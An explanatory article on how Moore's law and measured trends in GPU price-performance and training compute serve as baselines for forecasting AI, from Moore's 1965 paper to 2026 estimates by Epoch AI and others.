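# Moore's law as a baseline in compute-based AI forecasting

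## From transistor counts to computation per dollar

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. Chip makers kept close to the predicted pace for so long that the phrase now stands for steady exponential progress in computing generally, and forecasters of artificial intelligence use it in that looser sense. Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on chips, and models trained with more operations have tended to perform better. Someone forecasting what AI systems will be able to do in ten years can therefore start with the easier problem of estimating how many operations a developer will be able to afford by then. That number depends partly on how fast computation gets cheaper, and Moore's law is a common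 first guess, or baseline, for the rate.

These forecasts measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the format computers use for numbers with fractions). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Moore counted transistors, and converting transistor counts into the number of FLOP a developer can buy takes several steps.

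### What Moore stated

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers the cost of each, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect and be discarded, so past some point the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit in 1965, and observed that this number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for this rate to change much for at least ten years, and so projected 65,000 components per circuit by 1975.

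In the same article, Moore also predicted that the manufacturing cost per component would fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, a forecast that people quote much less often. A tenfold fall in five years is a halving every 18 months, so even in 1965 Moore expected component counts and costs to change at different rates.

Ten years later the count had roughly matched his projection, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had grown by a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, such as wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He saw room for only another factor of four from cleverness, so the overall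 rate had to drop, and he suggested a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The two-year figure was approximate. The 640-fold gain from larger chips and finer lines works out to a doubling every 1.7 years over the 16 years, and Moore wrote only that the new slope "might approximate" a doubling every two.

Some sources give the doubling time in Moore's law as 18 months. The computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) used this figure in *What Next?*, and the economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, attributed it to Moore's second look at the trend. In the text of his 1975 talk, however, Moore gave two years.

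### Density, speed and price

In practice, people use "Moore's law" for three quantities: transistor density (how many transistors fit on a given area of silicon), chip performance (how many operations a chip carries out per second), and performance per dollar. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) remarked in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that the term had by then come to cover almost every performance measure for computing hardware. Even Intel's *Press Kit* on the law includes cost alongside the transistor count, describing a doubling "with minimal rise in cost".

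For about four decades, treating density, performance and performance per dollar as interchangeable did little harm, because all three rose quickly together, though never at quite the same rate. Nordhaus calculated that computer performance grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001, even using the fast version of the law, with a doubling every 18 months.

Speed rose with density because, as Moore pointed out in 1965, a smaller structure can run faster while drawing the same power per unit of area. Each generation of chips thus had more and faster transistors without getting hotter, as long as engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank the parts. By the mid-2000s they had little room left to lower it, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Running a chip faster then produced more heat than it could shed.

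Clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its instructions, stopped growing exponentially in 2004, according to Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014). Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to add cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. A second core speeds up a program only if parts of the work can run at the same time.

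AI has mostly benefited from the split between density and performance. Lennart Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, pointed out that training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, whose partial results do not depend on one another. Graphics processors (GPUs), built to do thousands of such calculations at once, suit this work far better than the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. When AI researchers moved to GPUs, they gained a jump in usable speed that transistor counts would not have predicted. Heim concluded that Moore's law adds very little to an understanding of progress in AI hardware, and that anyone interested in a doubling of computing performance should measure it directly.

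Forecasters divide by dollars because a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much does nothing for a developer with a fixed budget. Performance per dollar can also improve when performance does not. Heim noted that if chip designs stop changing, manufacturers can spread their development costs over longer production runs, and prices can keep falling. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially a decade after clock speeds stalled in 2004.

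A trend measured per dollar can still slow or reverse. According to the same survey, the memory capacity a dollar buys grew almost perfectly exponentially for years and then slowed. The price of hard-drive storage fell for about 30 years, then rose for a while after floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011.

### Converting growth rates

Writers on this subject give growth as a doubling time, as a yearly percentage or in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, then

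yearly growth factor = 2^(1/*T*)

OOMs per year = log₁₀(2) / *T* ≈ 0.301 / *T*

For Moore's two years this gives a factor of 1.41 a year, or 41% growth, and 0.151 OOMs per year.

| Doubling time | Yearly growth | OOMs per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00× | 0.301 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 1.59× | 0.201 | 5.0 years |
| 2 years | 1.41× | 0.151 | 6.6 years |
| 2.5 years | 1.32× | 0.120 | 8.3 years |
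| 4 years | 1.19× | 0.075 | 13.3 years |

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences over a forecast's horizon. Over 20 years, a quantity grows about 10,000-fold if it doubles every 18 months, but 256-fold if it doubles every two and a half years.

Economists often use logarithmic rates, which are easy to mistake for ordinary percentage changes. A quantity that doubles in a year has a logarithmic growth rate of 69%, since e^0.693 ≈ 2. Nordhaus writes that the cost of a computation fell by 64% a year after 1980. This is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary fall of 47% a year, or a halving every 1.1 years. An ordinary fall of 64% a year would mean a halving every eight months.

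### The long record

Nordhaus compiled the most careful of the long-run series, using price and performance data on 253 computing devices. He rated them by how fast they performed standard tasks, with a person calculating by hand as one unit. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of that fall came after a sharp break around 1945, when electronic machines displaced mechanical ones. From 1945 to 1980, the cost halved about every 1.9 years. Computation was therefore getting cheaper at roughly the pace of Moore's law two decades before Moore described it, when computers used vacuum tubes and then single transistors. The pace varied, and he estimates that the cost took about three years to halve in the decade after 1975 and less than one year in the decade after that.

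In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 by how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy. He found that this number doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec used the curve much as AI forecasters do now. He estimated from the retina that matching the human brain would take about 100 million MIPS, assumed humanlike machines would make economic sense once that much hardware cost about $1,000, and used the curve to project that this would happen in the 2020s.

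Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, thought this growth was exponential, with a constant doubling time. Summing up their earlier work on information technology, they reported improvement of 19 to 37% a year, depending on the function, over more than a century, with no jumps when one technology replaced another. Nagy and colleagues reanalysed the same data and rejected a constant rate in all six series, including MIPS per dollar. They found that doubling times had been shrinking, but could not determine from the data whether the acceleration was continuous or had come in separate steps. The curves that fitted the past about equally well diverged wildly when extended into the future.

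The acceleration did not continue. The research group Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, much longer than Moravec's 12 months. A constant doubling time simplifies the record, but it has been a safer assumption than ever faster doubling.

The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traces much of the data behind both Nordhaus's and Koh and Magee's series back to Moravec. In its own comparison, MIPS per dollar has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s (doubling about every 1.5 years), while floating-point operations per dollar have grown tenfold every 7.7 years (doubling about every 2.3 years). The slower figure measures the kind of operation AI training uses, but it comes from general-purpose computers rather than AI chips.

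### Spending times price

The calculation on which compute-based forecasts rest is very simple:

training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Here "dollars spent" means the money spent on computation for one training run. The equation is true by definition, so a forecast based on it can be wrong only in its assumptions about the two factors. Their growth rates multiply, so their growth in OOMs adds. If FLOP per dollar doubles every two years (1.41× a year) and a developer triples its spending every year, training compute grows 4.2× a year. In OOMs per year, that is 0.151 + 0.477 = 0.628, and about a quarter of it comes from cheaper hardware.

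Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, recalled that advanced AI and robotics systems were stuck at about 1 MIPS for several decades. Computing power per dollar rose steeply over that period, but research budgets shrank just as fast. A forecast based only on Moore's law would have wrongly predicted rapid growth in the computing power of AI systems.

Analysts also use the equation to estimate how fast spending grew, by dividing growth in training compute by an assumed hardware trend. They did this with the 3.4-month doubling of training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018. Heim's point about GPUs affects this calculation. If training compute grows tenfold in a year and the analyst assumes Moore's 1.41× for hardware, the estimated growth in spending is 7.1×. If FLOP per dollar in fact doubled because developers had switched to better-suited chips, spending grew only fivefold.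 An accurate estimate requires the FLOP per dollar that developers actually got, which a transistor trend approximates poorly.

### From chip speed to FLOP per dollar

A chip's price-performance, measured in FLOP/s per dollar, is the manufacturer's published peak speed divided by the chip's price. Estimating the total FLOP that a dollar buys also requires assumptions about how long the chip stays in use and about its utilization, which is the average share of peak speed it achieves.

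The H100, an Nvidia GPU that AI developers bought in very large numbers from 2023 on, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000. Three years are about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds. If the chip is used for that long at 35% utilization, close to the one third that Heim reports from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, it does the equivalent of 3.3 × 10^7 seconds of full-speed work, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Dividing by $26,000 gives about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $79 million.

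The result depends on the assumed lifetime and utilization. Five years of use instead of three would raise it to 2.1 × 10^18, and 20% utilization would lower it to about 7 × 10^17. Nordhaus also had to assume a level of use for his historical machines, and chose 2,000 hours a year. The H100 in this example runs for the equivalent of about 3,070 hours a year at full speed.

The bigger problem is that Epoch AI's $26,000 price covers only the card. A developer also pays for the server around it, the network that links thousands of chips, electricity, the building, cooling and staff. These costs push the true FLOP per dollar below 10^18. A working computer can cost much more than its chip. Nordhaus gives the example of a Dell desktop from late 2005 that cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218.

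Heim suggests cloud rental prices as a check, since the hourly rate has to cover all of these costs plus the provider's profit. A cost of $26,000 spread over three years comes to about $1 an hour. If a cloud provider charged $2 an hour for the same chip, the developer would get about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar at the same utilization, half the figure above.

These omissions matter less for the growth rate. If lifetime, utilization and the chip's share of total cost all stay constant, they cancel out, and FLOP per dollar grows exactly as fast as the chip's price-performance. If one of them changes, for example because networking takes a growing share of the budget or developers replace their chips sooner, the trend in chip prices alone will give the wrong estimate of how fast training is getting cheaper.

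## How fast training compute has grown compared with Moore's law

For about half a century, the compute used to train AI systems grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Since around 2010, it has grown several times faster. Researchers agree on this much, but not on the newer rate. Their estimates of the doubling time since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years, depending mostly on which systems and years they include.

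### OpenAI's estimate

The best-known figure comes from *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They charted 15 systems, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew researchers to deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). The chart ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing systems that DeepMind presented in late 2017. They chose fairly well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

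For most systems they counted the operations directly. The AlexNet calculation runs:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image × 2 × 3

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, which produces the network's answer, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network and takes about twice as many operations. OpenAI gives the result as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days (the rounded inputs shown here give 0.0056).

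Where a paper lacked these details, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually one third for GPUs. AlexNet's developers had used two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, for five to six days:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two methods do not always agree this well. For Neural Architecture Search, a project in which one network designed others, counting operations gave 22 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 31. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. Errors of this size have little effect on the estimated doubling time because the total growth was so large. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is 18 doublings in just over five years. If the estimate for either system were off by a factor of three, the doubling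 time would still be between 3.1 and 3.8 months.

The choice of systems affects the trend more. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017 with a model that took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, about 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI left this model out of the trend and listed it in an appendix of important results that needed little compute. The trend therefore describes the projects that used the most compute, not typical research.

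The line of best fit had a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of 11.5× a year. OpenAI compared the 300,000-fold increase in training compute with the 7-fold increase that a two-year doubling would have produced. The first version of OpenAI's post, which AI Impacts quoted at the time, gave a 3.5-month doubling time and compared it with an 18-month Moore's law, which would have produced a 12-fold increase. The fitted value was 3.43 months, so the trend hardly changed between versions, and the main difference was that OpenAI switched to a slower Moore's law.

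In November 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added about ten older systems, going back to the perceptron, a simple neural network, in 1959. Compute in these systems doubled about every two years until 2012. Since the price of computation fell at roughly the same pace, developers' spending per training run cannot have changed very much in those five decades. The evidence is thin, however, because OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude for these older systems, and about ten points over half a century could miss long pauses, such as the decades at 1 MIPS that Moravec remembered. The data also exclude expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment in AI during that period.

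### Spending grew faster than chips improved

OpenAI attributed the growth after 2012 mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Based on OpenAI's inputs, the number of chips rose 400-fold between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search, from 2 to 800. Training time rose about 5-fold, from 5.5 days to 28, and each chip was only 2.7 times as fast.

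Dividing compute growth by growth in FLOP per dollar gives a similar picture. Suppose hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a common estimate for GPUs, and FLOP per dollar keeps pace with it. Then hardware contributes 1.32× a year:

11.5 / 1.32 ≈ 8.7

Spending on the largest training runs would have grown about 8.7× a year. Hardware accounts for 0.12 of the 1.06 orders of magnitude by which training compute grew each year, or 11%. If hardware doubled every two years instead, spending would still have grown 8.2× a year.

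Growth this fast was possible because spending started very low. If AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, the same assumptions put AlexNet's cost at about $140, which is plausible for two consumer graphics cards running for less than a week. Starting from $10 million, spending could not keep growing 8.7-fold a year for nearly as long, because it would soon exceed what anyone could pay.

The $10 million figure comes from Ryan Carey (2018), who calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* when this would happen. He assumed that the compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold about once a year and that the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Subtracting the growth rates correctly gives 1.05 to 1.3 years, so the money would run out slightly sooner.) A single experiment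 would then cost $20 billion in 3.5 to 4.5 years, roughly what Amazon or Google spent each year on all research and development. In five to six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share that the United States devoted to the Manhattan Project. Carey found that even new hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper than the usual trend would delay the limit by only three to four years. He therefore concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

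Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the OpenAI data could also be a reason to expect slower progress. People already knew roughly what AI had achieved since 2012. If those achievements had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each further increase would probably achieve less than they had assumed.

Four years after the OpenAI post, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the cost calculation with cloud prices. Extending the 3.4-month trend from the end of 2021, they found that the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026 if the price of computation stayed constant. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, this would happen only 11 months later, in May 2027.

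Lohn and Musser also expected chips to run short. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. They doubted that developers could keep thousands of processors working together efficiently, because the processors must constantly exchange results. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on the trend line.

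### More systems and a slower trend

In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov (2021) concluded that OpenAI's compute trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. By his count, the compute of the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 and less than once between 2018 and 2021. To return to the trend, a model would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

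In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the matter with a much larger dataset of 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, improve on earlier results, and be notable in some way, for example through more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. The researchers used their own judgment for systems from 2020 onward, which had had little time to collect citations. They estimated compute with OpenAI's methods, dropped a few systems with unusually low compute, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time. To get confidence intervals, they refitted each line 1,000 times on resampled data, multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

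| Trend | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3× |
| Large-scale systems, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3× |

For the years before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues also give a doubling time of 20 months in their abstract and 18 months in their conclusion. Both figures lie within the interval, as does the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. Sevilla and colleagues round the other doubling times to 6 and 10 months.

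The data from Sevilla and colleagues are consistent with OpenAI's for the years OpenAI studied. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months between AlexNet and AlphaZero, and 4.5 months for the systems after AlphaZero. A single line through the whole period has a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than for either part, because the later line starts well below the end of the earlier one. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower.

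Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. There may have been a single trend that slowed after 2017. Or a few companies may have begun to spend far more than everyone else in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, and created a separate group of large-scale systems. In that case, OpenAI's trend line ran from ordinary systems in 2012 to exceptionally expensive ones in 2017, and its slope combined steady growth with a one-off jump in budgets. The researchers prefer the second interpretation, partly because it fits the years after 2017 better.

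It also explains Lyzhov's result. Lyzhov started his comparison from AlphaGo Zero, a project far more expensive than its contemporaries. Three years later, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute, but it also cost less. Outside estimates cited by Sevilla and colleagues put its cost at $4.6 million and AlphaGo Zero's at $35 million. Even Carey's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, $10 million, is more than GPT-3's cost. One unusually expensive project can make growth look very fast if a trend ends there, or very slow if it starts there. For this reason, Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-setting models alone.

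The separate large-scale trend is the weakest part of their analysis. The researchers first picked its members by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to reproduce that selection. Some systems, such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, could reasonably fall on either side. Moving the threshold changed the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, but with so few systems, the slower growth might be noise. They also list possible real causes: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets and unpublished models. They write that they are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale systems.

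Whichever reading is correct, compute grew much faster than Moore's law. Even at the large-scale rate of 2.3× a year, spending would have to grow 1.8× a year if hardware improved 1.32× a year.

### Growth since 2020

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying these two figures gives 5.2×, close to the measured growth in compute even though they cover different periods. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper hardware now contributes about a quarter of the growth, compared with a ninth during the years OpenAI studied.

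The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Carey put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Between the two, training compute grew roughly 3,000-fold in under eight years, doubling about every eight months. Moore's law would have given a 15-fold increase, and the 3.4-month doubling trend would have led to a run about 50,000 times larger than Grok 4's.

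That run cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On the trend Carey examined, a single experiment would have cost $20 billion by about 2022. Carey, Lohn and Musser were all right that cost would end the 3.4-month doubling. But Lohn and Musser also expected AI developers to turn away from ever more compute, and developers instead kept increasing it about fivefold a year.

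Part of this growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. After that, they will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

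Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have bought an increasing share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in that year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in compute spending at 4× for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI.

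Carey's argument about cost also applies here, on a much larger scale. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. Sustaining growth of 4× a year would then require the world to more than double its investment in AI chips and data centers every year, from a level of nearly $1 trillion in 2026.

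### What the final training run leaves out

All of these training trends count the compute in a model's final training run, which produces the version the developer releases. That run has always been only part of the compute needed to develop a model, and since late 2024 it has become a less reliable measure of the total.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to behave usefully and solve problems. Until recently, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found new post-training methods that teach models to reason step by step, which let them match a model's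 performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model given $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one given $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time than it had under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, though it was not limited to OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, the largest training runs kept growing about 5× a year, but they often didn't produce the best-performing models, most of which used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

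OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of this money goes to experiments, the generation of training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers. The shares measured in FLOP are probably somewhat higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

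Even the compute of a single final run is becoming harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute that went into the larger model.

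## How the price-performance of AI chips is measured

The spending estimates above used two estimates of how fast GPU price-performance improves: 1.32× a year for the period OpenAI studied and 1.49× a year since 2023. Over a decade, the slower rate gives a 16-fold gain and the faster one a 54-fold gain. Other researchers have found rates outside this range. The estimates differ mostly because researchers count different things as performance, include different chips and take prices from different sources.

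### From two chips to a trend line

The simplest measurement compares two chips. Nvidia's flagship AI chip in 2016 was the P100, and one of its successors, the GB300, went on sale in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, adjusted for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance:

200 / 5.5 ≈ 36

Epoch AI, working from less rounded numbers, calculates a 37-fold gain in price-performance over nine years, which is 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance alone grew about 80% a year, but the price rose about 21% a year.

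Another pair of chips could give quite a different answer, so researchers usually collect the speeds and prices of many chips and fit a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance:

log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = *a* + *b* × year

The slope *b* is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, which can be converted into a doubling time. The confidence interval is wider when the chips scatter more around the line.

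In 2022, Epoch AI measured the price-performance of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It left out older GPUs, partly because most of them have no published speed in FLOP/s. It measured speed mainly at FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits, and checked the result at FP16, which uses 16 bits.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval (years) |
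|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best value in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| All with FP16 data | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 |

The price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning improved nearly as fast as Moore's law, but the sample had only 26 chips, and the difference from the overall trend was not statistically significant. The older chips in the sample were also middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available. AI developers getting better at choosing chips could have made this trend steeper, even if the chips on the market improved no faster. Epoch AI therefore preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years, the same figure Cotra had assumed in 2020, and considered anything below two or above three years implausible.

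### Huang's law and other estimates

Earlier estimates varied much more. In 2019, Asya Bergal found that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at FP32, every 3.0 years at FP16, and every 1.8 years at FP16 when the chip could multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI suspected that the last figure was low because it came from only nine data points. In 2018, the Median Group, a research organisation, had found a doubling time of 1.5 years at FP32.

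Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes even faster progress. Huang originally spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. In 2024 Nvidia presented a version with a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Both versions describe the speed of Nvidia's leading chips, not their cost.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 2024 version also changes the precision along the way. It starts with the P100, which performs 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. It ends with the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion, but at 4 bits and with sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's rated speed on data in which at least half the numbers are zero.

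The B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits without sparsity, according to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That is 118 times the P100's speed, or a doubling every 1.2 years over eight years. The same paper puts the B200's price at $40,000, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the P100's at $5,700. Performance per dollar therefore rose only about 17-fold, doubling about every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law.

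Epoch AI's later studies mostly produced results close to its 2022 one. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 AI chips, 33 of them with usable prices, and found that price-performance at FP32 doubled every 2.1 years (90% interval 1.6 to 2.9). Transistor counts on these chips doubled only every 2.9 years, slower than Moore's law in its original sense, but speed came closer to that rate, doubling every 2.3 years. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gave a rate equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the trend since the early 2010s as a doubling roughly every 2.5 years, and wrote that the newest chips continue it.

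### Two estimates from 2026

A straight line fitted to a list of chips gives a rarely sold model as much weight as one that fills data centers. In August 2026, Epoch AI avoided this problem by weighting chips by sales. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold by the total amount buyers paid for them.

This gives the 49% annual growth used above (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The H100 and H200 fell from 71% of spending in the third quarter of 2024 to 1% at the end of 2025, when two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, made up 79%.

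Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are a weak basis for a long-run trend. A series that stopped in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress. Even with the full data, the growth rate depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year, while the fitted line gives 49%. The 49% figure describes recent purchases well, but it does not show that the long-run trend has sped up.

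Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied the 102 data center GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. Speed at FP16 grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, but release prices rose 15% a year, doubling about every five years. Performance per dollar grew 41% a year at FP16, doubling every 2.0 years, and 31% a year at FP32, doubling every 2.5 years.

The speed of each year's most powerful GPU grew faster, by 69% a year, but its price rose 23% a year. Its performance per dollar therefore grew only about 38% a year, slightly less than for the whole range.

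| Study | Measured | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All GPUs, FP32 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips, FP32 | 39% | 2.1 |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data center GPUs with a share of the server | 30% | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data center GPUs, FP32 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data center GPUs, FP16 | 41% | 2.0 |
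| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data center GPUs, FP16 | 43% | 1.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data center GPUs, lowest precision available | 69% | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips sold, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 |

Zheng and colleagues report price declines of 30% and 41% a year for a given speed. If the price falls 30% a year, a dollar buys 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much performance each year, a gain of 43%. This is considerably faster than Rahman's 30%, which is growth in performance per dollar.

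### How much comes from lower precision

Neural networks still work well with imprecise arithmetic. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers is smaller than one for 32-bit numbers, so more fit on a chip, and each number needs half the memory. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed.

Chip makers combined this with circuits designed for neural networks. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017, Nvidia's V100 introduced tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers at once. Each first-generation tensor core could multiply two 4×4 matrices per cycle, which takes 64 multiply-adds.

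Epoch AI compared how fast the same chips run in different number formats. On average, they ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit tensor cores as in ordinary FP32, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. At the usual FP32 rate of improvement, an 8-fold gain would take about seven years.

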